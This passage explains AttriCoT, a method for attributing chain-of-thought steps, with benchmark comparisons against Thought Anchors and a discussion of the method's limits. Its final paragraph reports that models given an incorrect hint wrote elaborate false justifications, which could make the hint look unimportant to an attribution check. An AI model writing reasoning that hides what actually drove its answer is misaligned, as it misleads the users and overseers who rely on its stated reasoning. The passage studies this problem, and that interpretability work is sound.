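For each unit of the output, the test deletes up to 20% of the earlier units, only in MoRF order (highest-ranked first), and measures the fall in that unit's average log-probability. A larger area under the curve of this fall indicates a better attribution. Wei and colleagues tested four open reasoning models with 8 to 14 billion parameters on five datasets: school mathematics (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH500), questions from 14 fields (MMLU-Pro), graduate-level science (GPQA) and logic puzzles (ZebraLogic).

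They compared AttriCoT with Thought Anchors, which also removes one unit at a time but measures how much the model's probabilities for all possible next tokens change. They also asked language models to rank the earlier units by importance. The table shows the areas for the largest of the four models, a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen. The last column gives the best of the language models' rankings.

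| Dataset | AttriCoT | Thought Anchors | Best ranking by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 216.7 | 181.8 | 153.5 |
| MATH500 | 256.1 | 221.3 | 170.1 |
| MMLU-Pro | 264.4 | 228.2 | 178.2 |
| GPQA | 203.0 | 176.0 | 119.1 |
| ZebraLogic | 347.6 | 335.3 | 167.7 |

On this model, AttriCoT beat Thought Anchors by 15% to 19% on four datasets and by 4% on ZebraLogic. Across all four models, its lead ranged from 0% to 21%. Thought Anchors was ahead in one of the 20 comparisons, 292.4 to 291.7, a difference well within the margin of error. Removing pairs as well as single units made little difference, raising the area for this model on GSM8K from 216.7 to 218.6.

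AttriCoT's lead over Thought Anchors is partly due to the test's design. AttriCoT ranks units by the same quantity that the test measures, so its first removal always causes the largest possible drop. Thought Anchors measures the size of a change but not its direction, which is a disadvantage under MoRF. Neither this study nor the one on MExGen reports results for a random order, so it is unclear how much of each area an arbitrary ranking would achieve.

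These curves show which earlier units the later text depends on directly. Suppose a model writes "12 × 6 = 72", then "72 − 10 = 62", and answers "62". Deleting the multiplication hardly changes the probability of the answer, because the multiplication affects the answer only through the subtraction, which is left in place and still contains 62. AttriCoT can trace such links one at a time because it attributes every step. Measuring the multiplication's full effect would require the model to rewrite the rest of the chain without it, which takes much more computation.

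The curves do not show that the written steps describe the model's internal computation. A model could reach 62 internally and then write the calculation as a justification, and its later words would still depend on its earlier ones. Wei and colleagues make this distinction and say that AttriCoT measures only how steps contribute to later text.

In some studies, models that received an incorrect hint wrote elaborate false justifications for it. Deleting the hint from the prompt could reveal that the model relied on it. But if the false justification stays in place, it may keep the answer probable on its own, which would make the hint look unimportant.
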